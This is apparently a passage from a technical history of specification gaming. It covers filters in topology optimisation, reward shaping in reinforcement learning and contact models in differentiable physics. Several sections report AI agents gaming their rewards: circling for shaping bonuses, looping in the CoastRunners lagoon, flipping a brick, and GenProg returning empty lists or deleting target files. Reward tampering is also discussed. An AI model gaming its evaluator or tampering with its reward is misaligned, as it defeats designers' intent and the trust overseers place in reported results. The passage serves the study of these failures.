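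The weight $H_{ki}$ falls linearly with the distance between elements $k$ and $i$ and reaches zero at the radius $r$. A very small radius leaves the slopes unchanged, while an infinite one makes all the slopes equal and spreads the material evenly.

The filter takes a few lines of code and worked well in practice, but in 1998 nobody had proved that it led to a well-defined problem. Sigmund and Petersson wrote that such methods produce "pictures that people want to see" without anyone knowing which problem the pictures solve. Papadopoulos (2023), in *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem*, notes a later justification, which is that under suitable conditions the filtered slopes are the true gradient when distance between designs is measured differently. The method is still used, for example in *Sequential topology optimization* (2026).

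The density filter changes the problem itself. It computes the stiffness from averaged densities,

$$\tilde\rho_e = \frac{\sum_j H_{ej}\,\rho_j}{\sum_j H_{ej}}, \qquad K = \sum_e \tilde\rho_e^{\,p} K_e ,$$

and the optimiser follows the exact gradient of this new objective. (The averaging is over neighbouring elements of one design, unlike random smoothing, which averages the objective over many perturbed designs.)

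With a radius of 1.5 element widths, the filter gives an element a weight of 1.5, each of its four edge neighbours 0.5 and each of its four diagonal neighbours 0.086. In a checkerboard, a solid element has solid diagonal neighbours and void edge neighbours, so its filtered density is $1.843/3.843 = 0.48$. A void element gets 0.52. With $p = 3$, the average stiffness is 0.126, practically the same as that of a uniform grey. The four-node elements are as inaccurate as before, but the optimiser can no longer build the pattern that benefits from the inaccuracy.

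### Limits on perimeter and slope

Another approach is to add a constraint. One can limit the total length of all the edges in the design, including those of the holes:

$$\sum_k \ell_k\, |\Delta\rho_k| \le P^{*},$$

where $\ell_k$ is the length of the border between two neighbouring elements and $\Delta\rho_k$ the jump in density across it. A checkerboard of area $A$ with elements of width $h$ has a perimeter of about $2A/h$. Halving the elements doubles it, so a fixed limit soon rules the pattern out. Mathematicians have proved that the problem with this limit has a solution.

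The perimeter limit is harder to use than a filter. It has no direct relation to the width of a bar, so a designer has to find a good value by experiment, and a value that is too low may leave no feasible design. The limit also applies to the whole structure, so a design can have a few very thin bars as long as it saves perimeter elsewhere. The formula also introduces an evaluator error of its own, smaller than the one the limit was meant to fix, because it measures the perimeter incorrectly. An edge at 45 degrees to the mesh becomes a staircase, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as the true edge, so the optimiser favours edges parallel to the mesh.

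A limit on the slope of the density at every point, $|\partial\rho/\partial x_i| \le c$, means that neighbouring elements can differ in density by at most $ch$, so any remaining checkerboard fades as the mesh gets finer. Petersson and Sigmund proved that a solution exists and that the computed designs converge to one. But the method needs up to two constraints per element, or 10,800 for the finer of the two beams above, and Sigmund and Petersson considered it too slow for practical design. One can instead add a penalty such as $\frac{\varepsilon}{q}\int |\nabla\rho|^q\,dx$ with $q > 1$ to the compliance, which also guarantees a solution.

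Changing the elements is only a partial remedy. Higher-order elements take much more computation and do not remove the mesh dependence. In *A Q4/Q4 continuum structural topology optimization implementation*, Rahmatalla and Swan (2004) kept the four-node elements but placed the densities at the nodes and interpolated between them, which makes a checkerboard of elements impossible. On a beam of 60 by 10 elements, the optimiser produced layers and islands of material instead. These faded on finer meshes, but the number of thin bars grew until Rahmatalla and Swan also limited the perimeter.

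### What the proofs guarantee

Bourdin (2001) proved in *Filters in topology optimization* that the density-filtered problem has a solution. The proof takes a sequence of designs whose compliance approaches the lowest possible value. Because their densities lie between 0 and 1, some subsequence has an average density that converges over every fixed region, and these averages define a limiting design. Without a filter, the proof fails at this point. Ever finer stripes of solid and void average out to a density of 0.5, but they do not have the stiffness of a grey material with that density, so the limiting design may have much higher compliance than the designs that led to it. With a filter, the stiffness at each point depends only on an average density over a fixed neighbourhood. That average converges, so the stiffness does too, and the limiting design achieves the lowest compliance.

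Bourdin also proved that, for a fixed filter, some sequence of computed designs converges to a solution as the mesh gets finer. The experiments used half of a symmetrical beam:

| Elements | Filter radius | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 60 × 20 | 0.015 | 223.42 |
| 90 × 30 | 0.015 | 232.32 |
| 150 × 50 | 0.015 | 232.52 |
| 195 × 65 | 0.015 | 224.49 |
| 60 × 20 | 0.05 | 309.10 |
| 90 × 30 | 0.05 | 283.52 |
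| 150 × 50 | 0.05 | 281.65 |

In the first row, the filter radius was smaller than an element, so the filter did nothing and checkerboards appeared. Bourdin attributes the low compliance to the checkerboards' false stiffness and does not accept the value. But the 195 × 65 mesh reached nearly the same value with a working filter, so the compliance value alone was not enough to detect the error. Detecting it required looking at the design or recomputing its stiffness.

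The proof is weaker for the unfiltered densities than for the filtered ones. Bourdin showed only that the regional averages of the unfiltered densities converge, which does not rule out an ever finer checkerboard, because its averages also converge. Designers may want to build from the unfiltered densities because they have sharper edges. Papadopoulos closed much of this gap by proving that every isolated optimum, meaning one with no other optimum arbitrarily close to it, has a sequence of computed optima whose unfiltered densities converge closely enough to exclude a persistent checkerboard. But it is still unknown whether the optima in practical problems are isolated in the required sense, and the theorem does not guarantee that an optimiser will find the right sequence. The standard test beam has at least two local optima, and an optimiser may stop at either.

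### The price of a length scale

Someone has to choose the filter radius, and the choice affects the design. On Bourdin's 150 × 50 mesh, the wider filter raised the compliance by 21%, from 232.52 to 281.65. Rahmatalla and Swan optimised a bridge with a 1,000-metre span and warned that filters and perimeter limits can remove potentially important details from large structures. A radius is easier to justify than a perimeter limit because it roughly sets the minimum width of a bar. If a workshop cannot make bars thinner than 5 millimetres, the filter adds a missing part of the true objective as well as hiding the evaluator's error. Curvature limits on Drela's aerofoils were harder to choose because no such rule was available.

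Filters also blur a sharp edge into a band of grey about twice as wide as the radius. The exponent $p$ gives this grey too little stiffness for the material it uses, which probably explains part of the 21%. Bourdin found that one simple version of the filter prevented full density at the boundary of the block, while another encouraged it, and so mirrored the design across the boundary instead. *STORX* (2026), an open-source program for shape and topology optimisation, restricts the averaging to the region where the optimiser may place material.

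To sharpen the edges, designers now often pass the filtered density through a smoothed step function, which moves values towards 0 or 1. *Multi-Material Topology Optimization for Targeted Structural Dynamic Vibration Attenuation* (2026) makes the step steeper gradually during the optimisation. *Towards end-to-end optimization in multimaterial 3D printing* (2026) also uses a step, but does the blurring by solving a differential equation of the type

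$$-\,r^2 \nabla^2 \tilde\rho + \tilde\rho = \rho ,$$

whose matrix the program has to assemble only once.

Similar errors recur when engineers change the evaluator. To save computation, multiresolution methods describe the material at a finer resolution than the mesh used to compute its displacement. Optimisers then produce disconnected fragments inside single elements, which the coarse analysis treats as joined. *Design and analysis adaptivity in multi‐resolution topology optimization* notes that standard versions of these methods depend on filtering to suppress the fragments, and instead uses more accurate elements where fragments are likely to appear. Similar rapid oscillations also appear in problems other than stiffness. *Differentiable Lagrangian Shock Hydrodynamics with Application to Stable Shock Acceleration* (2025) differentiates through a simulation of shock waves and filters these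 oscillations out of the gradient before each update.

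## Hand-written rewards for game-playing and robot agents, 1998 to 2020

An aerodynamic optimiser always has a gradient to follow, because a flow simulator can score any wing. In reinforcement learning, the agent (the program that learns to act) may receive a reward only at the end, for instance when it reaches a goal. An agent that starts by acting at random may never reach the goal, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add rewards for progress along the way, which is called reward shaping. Shaping can make a hopeless task learnable, but the designer can then make mistakes in the formula for the added rewards as well as in the original one.

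### The bicycle that rode in circles

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes an agent that learned to balance a simulated bicycle. At each moment, the agent received the tilt of the bicycle, the angle of the handlebars, and how fast both were changing, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. It was punished for falling over and received no other reward. After about 500 falls, on average, it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

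In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) added a destination to a bicycle-riding task. The destination was 1,000 metres from the start, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024). Their first experiments rewarded the agent for progress towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the agent rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, behaviour that the reward function did in fact reward.

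Suppose the bonus was one point for each metre the bicycle got closer to the goal. If it rode in a circle of radius 30 metres around the start, it would get about 60 metres closer during half of each lap and move the same distance away during the other half. Moving away loses no points, so each lap would earn about 60. After 17 laps the agent would have more than the 1,000 points it would get for riding straight to the goal, and it could keep earning points for as long as it stayed upright.

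Randløv and Alstrøm trained their agent with Sarsa(λ), which estimates how much future reward each action will bring and corrects the estimates as the agent gains experience. Sarsa(λ) does not follow the gradient of the expected reward, so their experiment, a well-known early case of a badly shaped reward, is not strictly a case of gradient-based optimisation.

### A bonus that cannot pay for a loop

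Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe to add. Let $s$ be the current state of the agent and its surroundings, and $s'$ the next state. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, a number usually just below 1 by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. The bonus for each step is

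$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent earns something when the potential rises and pays it back when the potential falls. Over a path $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\bigr] + \bigl[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\bigr] + \cdots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, the last term vanishes because $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero. If the task can end, the designer has to set the potential to zero in every final state, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses. Otherwise the total shaping reward would depend on where the agent finished.

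Either way, the total bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. The bonus shifts every policy's expected return (the discounted total reward) by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best or how the others rank.

Klassen's slides illustrate this with a bicycle on a row of four positions that leads to a goal. Each move loses one point, the last move, into the goal, earns 100, and rewards are not discounted. The table compares the original task with two bonuses. The first gives 3 points for each forward move before the last. The second uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 at the four positions, and 9 at the goal.

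| Bonus | Forward move | Backward move | One step forward and back | Straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| 3 for each forward move | +2 | −1 | +1 | 106 |
| Difference in potential | +2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

With the simple bonus, every detour earns a point, so the agent does best to put off the goal for ever. With the potential, a detour costs two points, just as it did in the original task, and every route to the goal earns exactly nine points more than before. (The potential at the goal is not zero here, but without discounting only differences in potential matter, so one could subtract 9 from all of them.)

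With discounting, a single loop can still earn a small bonus. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common belief that it earns nothing. If the potential is −1 at the start and $\gamma = 0.99$, a six-step loop earns $1 - 0.99^6$, or about 0.06. Repeating the loop forever earns a total of 1, but going to the goal earns the same bonus of 1 plus the goal's own reward.

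Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy look best in some task, unless the designer knows more about how the task works. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes later work that extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time and to tasks with a fixed time limit.

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) used PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, to train agents to cross a small grid. One version of the reward, like the bicycle's, gave a bonus for every move closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. They calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells forever would earn about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task.

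### The boat in the lagoon

In the computer game CoastRunners, players understand that the aim is to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), researchers used this score as an agent's reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon and steered the boat in a large circle there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

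OpenAI calls the boat a reinforcement learning agent but doesn't name the algorithm, so we can't tell from this case whether a policy gradient would find the lagoon. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) provides better evidence with a miniature version of the game. It is a set of small environments, each with a visible reward and a hidden measure of what the designer wants. In the boat race, the agent loses one point for every move and gains three for entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. It can therefore earn a net one point every two moves by stepping on and off the same arrow, without making progress around the track.

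Leike and colleagues trained one agent with A2C, a policy-gradient method, and another with Rainbow, which learns the values of actions. Both learned to collect the visible reward well, but they did badly on the hidden measure in the environments where it differed from the visible reward. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) later reports that an agent trained with PPO on only the visible reward in the boat race finds the exploit by itself. The researchers had to train agents on the hidden measure to get boats that raced properly.

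Krakovna and colleagues describe the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward, whereas OpenAI describes them as the game's own score. The distinction affects the remedy. If the base reward is for finishing and the targets are a bonus, the designer can replace the bonus with a potential that rises along the course, so that circling in the lagoon is no longer worthwhile. But if the score is the base reward, the theorem implies that circling remains the best policy under any potential-based bonus. Rewarding each target only once would stop the circling in either case. However, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that one-time bonuses can still change which path an agent prefers, so the boat might take a detour to collect them.

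### The upside-down brick

The Lego arm from the beginning of this history comes from Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. A simulated arm with nine joints had 7.5 seconds to pick up one brick and stack it on another. With a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and nothing otherwise, the arm made no progress on the full task. Popov and colleagues therefore added rewards for the stages before it:

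- 0.125 for having the fingertips close to the first brick
- 0.25 for having that brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, on the assumption that only a held brick could be that high
- 1 for having the bricks stacked.

The most detailed version also had terms that rose smoothly as the hand neared the brick and as the brick neared its place.

While designing these rewards, the researchers at one point calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, so flipping the brick earned reward. Krakovna and colleagues' summary suggests that more height earned more reward, but the published grasping reward is a fixed 0.25 above a height threshold. With such a reward, flipping the brick on the table is enough, and lifting it higher earns nothing more.

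The training method, DDPG, uses gradients. One neural network learns to predict the future reward of an action, and another chooses the action. Backpropagation through the first network gives the gradient for updating the second. This gradient comes from the learned prediction, so a jump in the hand-written reward formula at 3 centimetres doesn't stop the learning.

In another failed version, the arm held the brick without stacking it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. The reward for stacking was four times the reward for holding, so stacking probably still scored higher under the formula. But until the arm discovered stacking, letting go would only have reduced its reward. Correcting a reference point would not fix this, because the arm had to go through that loss to learn to stack.

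Popov and colleagues also avoided most of the shaping by starting training episodes at random points along the successful movements of a controller they had trained earlier, so the arm often began close to success. With the plain reward for stacked bricks, every run then learned the task within a million steps, which would take less than an hour on 16 robots. This method removes the intermediate formulas that the arm had exploited, but it requires a demonstrator or controller that can already do at least part of the task. Better algorithms can also make shaping unnecessary. About 20 years after Randløv and Alstrøm, other researchers trained a single agent to ride to the target without shaping, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model*.

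### Evolved creatures and simulator bugs

Many of the best-known stories of gaming involve no gradients of this kind. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, asked researchers for first-hand accounts and selected 32 anecdotes, all of them about evolutionary algorithms. Such an algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one with a fitness function, and copies the best with random changes. Several of the candidates exploited errors in the evaluator:

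| Task | Error in the evaluator | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Swim (Karl Sims's virtual creatures) | The simulator accumulated errors during fast motion | Creatures that twitched small body parts and shot through the water |
| Move across the ground (soft robots) | The simulator took longer time steps for bodies with few cells | Tiny bodies that sank into the ground between steps and moved on the force that pushed them out |
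| Stop a landing aircraft gently | Forces too large for the computer to store could roll over to zero | Brakes that applied an enormous force and got a perfect score |
| Score points in the Atari game Q*bert | After a certain sequence of moves, the game did not advance to the next level | Play that scored nearly a million points, against a previous record of about 24,000 |

The choice of optimiser could matter in the aircraft brake example. Until the stored number overflows, more force means a worse score, so an exact gradient would point towards gentler braking and away from the bug. An evolutionary algorithm can land beyond the overflow with one large random change. A policy gradient could too, but only if the policy already tried such forces occasionally. The Q*bert player is a borderline case because its algorithm, evolution strategies, shifts the network's parameters towards random changes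 that scored well, which works much like a zeroth-order gradient estimate.

The optimiser seems to matter less when the formula itself is wrong. Krcah used evolution to breed virtual creatures for jumping, and first measured fitness by the height of the centre of gravity. Some creatures grew into tall towers. Krcah then measured how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. The next creatures were long poles with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung their foot into the air, and some scored almost ten times better than before without jumping. The second measure has nearly the same flaw as the Lego brick reward, which a gradient method exploited. Both designers measured the height of a part that was at the bottom only as long as nothing turned over.

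Lehman and colleagues also describe GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolution and uses the number of passed tests as its fitness. When used to fix a sorting program, it produced one that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list counted as sorted. In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the faulty comparison then gave every candidate a perfect score. Researchers encountered the same weakness in test suites when they began to train language models on them.

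### The 2020 account of causes, and an objection

By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind had collected about 60 examples of gaming from both kinds of optimiser. They traced them to four causes: badly designed shaping, an incomplete description of the final outcome, false assumptions about the simulator or the world, and tampering, where the agent changes the reward itself or the means of computing it. For the brick, they suggested a fuller description of the outcome, requiring the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers can easily forget one such condition, and a stronger algorithm is more likely to find the intricate solution that the omission allows.

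Agents could exploit software bugs outside simulators too. The designer of a traffic-management system might assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security flaws, and a capable enough agent could find one. Reward tampering is also harder to prevent in the real world than in a sealed simulation, because the reward function is stored on a physical computer, or the preferences it represents are in people's heads.

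Researchers sometimes welcome surprising solutions. Krakovna and colleagues note that if the purpose is to test a learning algorithm, a clever exploit is a good sign because it shows that the algorithm can find high reward. They also compare the flipped brick with Move 37, which astonished experts and proved pivotal in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. They place both on a spectrum and know of no objective way to separate the good surprises from the bad.

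A strange solution can still serve the designer's goal. In Go, winning was both the proxy and the true objective, so a strange move that helped to win was useful to the designer. Other cases can be sorted by testing the solution under new conditions. Lehman and colleagues describe two-wheeled robots that evolved to reach a light by spinning towards it instead of steering smoothly, the textbook solution. Spinning worked at higher speeds and better tolerated differences between individual robots. They also describe an evolved electronic circuit that told two signals apart perfectly, but only at the temperature of the laboratory. The circuit also depended on quirks of one particular chip, so whether it counts as a success depends on whether the design had to work on other chips.

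In some cases, whether a behaviour counts as gaming the objective depends entirely on what the designer wanted. One team evolved a catalogue of ways for a six-legged robot to walk, so that it could cope with broken legs. They assumed that the entry for walking with no foot touching the ground would stay empty. The algorithm filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This gait is useful for a robot with damaged feet, but it would not suit a designer who had banned foot contact to protect the floor.

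### Where the shaping theorem stops

The theorem guarantees only that a bonus does not change which policy is best under the base reward as the evaluator computes it. It therefore can't fix a score that rewards hitting targets instead of finishing the race, or a simulator that lets creatures gain energy by twitching. An agent that has found such an exploit will keep using it, whatever potential function defines the bonus.

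The theorem also does not guarantee that training reaches the best policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that, for several common algorithms, shaping with a potential leads to the same updates as starting with different estimates of future reward. A good potential therefore gives the agent a head start, but a bad one can misdirect it for a long time.

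Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured this on a grid where a strip of lava with a single gap lay between the start and the goal. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start, and it had to be zero wherever an episode ended, including in the lava. An agent halfway to the goal therefore got a bonus of about 0.5 for stepping into the lava, but only about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole episode the bonuses add up to the same total either way, so dying is never the best policy. But early in training, agents with a straight-line distance potential died in the lava more than twice as often.

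These agents also learned no faster than agents without shaping. A potential based on the shortest walkable path did speed up learning on the lava grid. But on an easier grid with a wall instead of lava, some agents using this potential that could see only a small area around them got stuck in loops and never learned. The theorem rules out loops as a way to raise the total reward, but a policy can still get stuck in one.

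*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared potential-based and ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal difference in how fast it learned. The potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their scale, however, so designers would have less need to tune each term's weight by hand. Many designers still write ordinary bonuses and penalties. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight simple checks to the rewards in 19 publications on self-driving cars, most of them from leading conferences and journals, and found several recurring design flaws.

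## Simulated physics, smooth contact models and the gradients they give, 2012 to 2026

A walking robot moves by pushing against the floor, and this contact makes gradient-based optimisation difficult. While a foot is in the air, the floor exerts no force on it, and moving the foot slightly up or down doesn't change that. When the foot lands on a hard floor, the force jumps. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a billiard shot that should send a black ball to a target. If the white ball misses the black one, a slightly different shot misses it too, so the gradient is zero and can't be used to correct the aim.

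Researchers have softened the simulated physics so that the optimiser always has a gradient to follow, and have tried other ways of estimating the gradient. Gaming occurs when the gradient is correct but the simulation is wrong, because the optimiser can then reach an excellent score with a motion that would fail on a real robot. Errors in the gradient alone are not gaming, and usually leave the optimiser with a poor score, which the designer can see.

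### Forces that act from a distance

Mordatch, Todorov and Popović (2012), in *Discovery of Complex Behaviors through Contact-Invariant Optimization*, wanted animated characters to get up, climb and do handstands without copying recorded human movements. The user specifies only a goal, such as where the torso should end up, and the optimiser chooses the whole movement. Their method, contact-invariant optimisation, divides the movement into 10 to 20 phases of half a second each. The designer lists the patches of the body that may touch something, such as the palms and soles. Each patch $i$ has a variable $c_i \ge 0$ in each phase, and a large value means that the patch should touch a surface throughout that phase. The optimiser adjusts these variables together with the movement to minimise

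$$L = L_{\text{contact}} + L_{\text{physics}} + L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{hint}} .$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ measures how far the movement misses the goal and how much effort it takes, and $L_{\text{hint}}$ is an optional term that encourages balance. The contact term is

$$L_{\text{contact}} = \sum_t \sum_i c_i \left( \lVert e_{i,t} \rVert^2 + \lVert \dot e_{i,t} \rVert^2 \right),$$

where $e_{i,t}$ combines the distance and the angle between the patch and the nearest surface at time $t$, and $\dot e_{i,t}$ is how fast they change. A foot in the air with a large $c_i$ is therefore expensive.

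With only this term, the optimiser would set every $c_i$ to zero. To prevent this, the variables also determine how cheaply each patch can exert force. At each moment, the program looks for the contact and muscle forces that best explain the movement, and it penalises the squared force at patch $i$ with the weight

$$W_i = \frac{0.01}{c_i^2 + 0.001} .$$

The weight is 10 when $c_i = 0$ and about 0.01 when $c_i = 1$, so the penalty on the same force falls by a factor of about a thousand. $L_{\text{physics}}$ measures the part of the movement that the forces do not account for.

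This calculation does not require the patch to touch anything. With a large $c_i$, the floor can push on a foot that is still in the air, but the objective adds a penalty that grows with the gap. The optimiser can then reduce the penalty gradually by lowering the foot, instead of relying on chance to make contact.

The optimisation runs in three stages. The first starts from a motionless pose and uses only $L_{\text{task}}$, so the character reaches the goal by physically impossible means, which Mordatch and colleagues compare to "wishful thinking". The second adds the other terms, with physics at a tenth of its full weight, and the third gives physics its full weight and drops the hint. Computing each animation with finite-difference gradients took 2 to 10 minutes on an ordinary four-core computer. The usual pattern of footsteps in walking emerged by itself, and one character climbed onto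 another when a target was too high to reach alone.

### What a soft constraint leaves to exploit

Suppose a character gains $a$ points for each centimetre it floats above the floor, and a soft constraint subtracts $w h^2$ points for a height of $h$. The total, $ah - wh^2$, is greatest at

$$h = \frac{a}{2w} .$$

With $a = 1$ and $w = 1$, the character floats half a centimetre above the floor. With $w = 100$ it floats 0.005 centimetres above it, and no finite weight brings it down completely. The gradient is exact throughout. Starting with a huge weight would make the search very slow. The optimiser overshoots unless $\eta$, which sets its step length, is below $1/w$, and with such short steps the rest of the movement would hardly change. Raising the weight in stages avoids much of this problem.

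Floating also happened in practice. Mordatch (2015), in *Automated Discovery and Learning of Complex Movement Behaviors*, describes a later version with a more realistic model of the body, in which characters could visibly float if the weights on physics and contact were too low. In this version, the contact force $f$ itself sets the contact variable, through a smooth switch:

$$c = \tfrac12 \tanh(k_1 f - k_2) + \tfrac12 .$$

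The optimiser ran once with $k_1 = 10$ and $k_2 = 3$, then again with $k_1 = 20$ and $k_2 = 2$. For a force of 0.1 in the program's units, the change raises $c$ from 0.018 to 0.5, which makes the penalty for using that force across a gap about 28 times as large. Even so, the final muscle signals would not reproduce the movement in an ordinary simulation, partly because the optimiser only approximately satisfied the laws of physics.

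Some odd movements had causes other than the soft constraints. The 2012 model put all of a character's mass in the torso, which in effect gave the limbs infinitely strong muscles with no penalty for using them. Characters walked with bent knees or held their arms out, and occasionally sat down unnecessarily. Sitting reduced the sum of squared contact forces, and no term counted the effort of getting up again. A heavier physics penalty would not fix this, because the formula omits effort, which the designer cares about. It would at least have counted more heavily against the physically impossible leaps that characters sometimes made when a movement had too few phases.

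### First-order and zeroth-order estimates at a jump

A differentiable simulator computes a movement and also its derivatives, so it can supply first-order gradients where reinforcement learning would use a policy gradient. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, compared the two. Both estimate the slope of an averaged objective, $F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[f(\theta + w)]$, where $w$ is random noise with smoothing width $\sigma$. The averaging turns a jump into a gentle slope. From $N$ random samples, the estimates are

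$$\hat g_1 = \frac1N \sum_i \nabla f(\theta + w_i), \qquad \hat g_0 = \frac1N \sum_i \frac{f(\theta + w_i) - f(\theta)}{\sigma^2}\, w_i ,$$

where $\hat g_1$ is first-order and $\hat g_0$ zeroth-order.

Let $f$ be 0 for negative inputs and 1 otherwise. At $\theta = 0$ with $\sigma = 1$, the averaged objective has a slope of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4. But $f$ is flat on both sides of the jump and no sample lands exactly on it, so the sampled derivatives average to zero however many are taken. The zeroth-order estimate is right on average because it compares values of $f$ on the two sides.

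Many simulators replace the jump with a steep ramp, which makes the first-order estimate correct in theory. Suppose the ramp is 0.01 wide and has a slope of 100. Only about 0.4% of samples land on it, so 100 samples all miss it about two times in three. The estimate is then exactly zero, and because every sample gives zero, nothing looks wrong. If one sample does land on the ramp, the estimate is 1, which is two and a half times too large. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias".

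Stiff contact also makes first-order estimates noisy. In one test, the optimiser pushed one block into another, with contact modelled as a spring. The first-order estimator did better than the zeroth-order one at a spring stiffness of 10, but worse at 1,000. The noise in a zeroth-order estimate depends on the range of the scores, the length of the task and the number of controls, but not on how steep the physics is. First-order estimates also become noisier over long chaotic motions, such as those of a double pendulum, because sensitivities multiply from step to step.

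These errors can change where the optimiser ends up as well as how fast it gets there. In another example, a ball had to strike a pivoting bar and transfer as much momentum as possible. The first-order method adjusted the shot until the ball missed the bar, and never recovered. The zeroth-order method stopped at a safer shot. This was not gaming, because the simulator correctly gave the missed shot a bad score.

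Suh and colleagues proposed mixing the estimates:

$$\hat g_\alpha = \alpha\, \hat g_1 + (1 - \alpha)\, \hat g_0 .$$

The obvious choice is the $\alpha$ that minimises the noise, $\alpha = s_0^2/(s_0^2 + s_1^2)$, where $s_0^2$ and $s_1^2$ are the measured variances. At the jump above, $s_1^2$ is zero, so this rule would rely entirely on the wrong estimate. They therefore also limit the disagreement. If $\varepsilon$ bounds the likely error of the zeroth-order estimate and $\gamma$ is the largest error the designer accepts, then $\alpha$ must satisfy

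$$\varepsilon + \alpha\, \lVert \hat g_1 - \hat g_0 \rVert \le \gamma .$$

With a disagreement of 0.4, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, $\alpha$ can be at most 0.125. When $\varepsilon$ alone exceeds $\gamma$, the method uses only the zeroth-order estimate. In a tennis-like game with 21 adjustable parameters, the mixture learned slightly faster than the zeroth-order method, while the first-order method still missed many balls.

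### Contact models that give wrong gradients

A program can compute the wrong slope even for a single bounce. In *Differentiable Physics Simulations with Contacts*, Zhong, Han and Brikis (2022) simulated a ball that moves down at a steady speed $v$, without gravity, and bounces perfectly off the floor. Starting the ball 1 centimetre higher delays the bounce, so the ball finishes 1 centimetre lower. The correct slope of final height with respect to starting height is therefore −1.

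Now let the simulator advance in steps of $\Delta t$ and reverse the velocity at the end of the step in which the ball reaches the floor. If the ball falls for $n$ steps out of $N$, its final height is

$$p_N = p_0 - v\,n\,\Delta t + v\,(N - n)\,\Delta t .$$

Automatic differentiation treats $n$ as fixed and returns a gradient of +1. But $n$ rises by one each time the starting height rises by $v\Delta t$, and the final height then drops by $2v\Delta t$. The graph is therefore a sawtooth with a slope of +1 between drops and an average slope of −1. Smaller steps shrink the teeth but don't change their slope. Calculating the exact time of impact within the step fixes the problem.

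| Contact model | Computed slope (correct: −1) |
|---|---|
| Instant change of velocity, exact time of impact (three programs) | −1.00 |
| Instant change of velocity, no exact time of impact (two programs) | +1.00 |
| Springs, in the simulator Warp | −1.57 |
| Springs, in the simulator Brax | +1.00 |
| Correction of position, in Warp and Brax | about 0 |

The last method moves a ball that has sunk into the floor back to the surface. The ball ends up at the same height wherever it started, so its starting height no longer affects the result.

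Optimisation can succeed even with a wrong gradient. When Zhong and colleagues used the simulators to throw a ball at a target, the optimiser learned to hit it with every simulator, but which of two throws it found depended on the sign of the first gradient. In a harder task, the optimiser had to push one ball into another so that the second ball stopped near a given point. None of the simulators computed the correct gradients. With both spring models, and with the simulators that lacked an exact time of impact, the optimiser did not reach the best possible loss of about 1.40. In three of these cases it barely pushed the ball and finished with a loss of about 2.

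The same task shows why spring stiffness is hard to choose. At a stiffness of 100, the simulator computed a starting loss of 2.39 instead of about 2.06, because the surfaces were too soft to represent the collision. At 100,000, the starting loss was about right, but the gradients made learning unstable.

### Soft gradients for hard contact

Paulus and colleagues tried to get useful gradients while keeping contact hard. They worked with MJX, a differentiable version of the robot simulator MuJoCo, in which the contact force grows as one body sinks into another. In such simulators, smaller time steps correct the gradient because the force changes smoothly during the collision. But using very small steps throughout a simulation takes too much time and memory. Their version therefore computes each step with two methods of different accuracy and retries with a smaller step if the results differ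 too much, so it takes tiny steps only during collisions.

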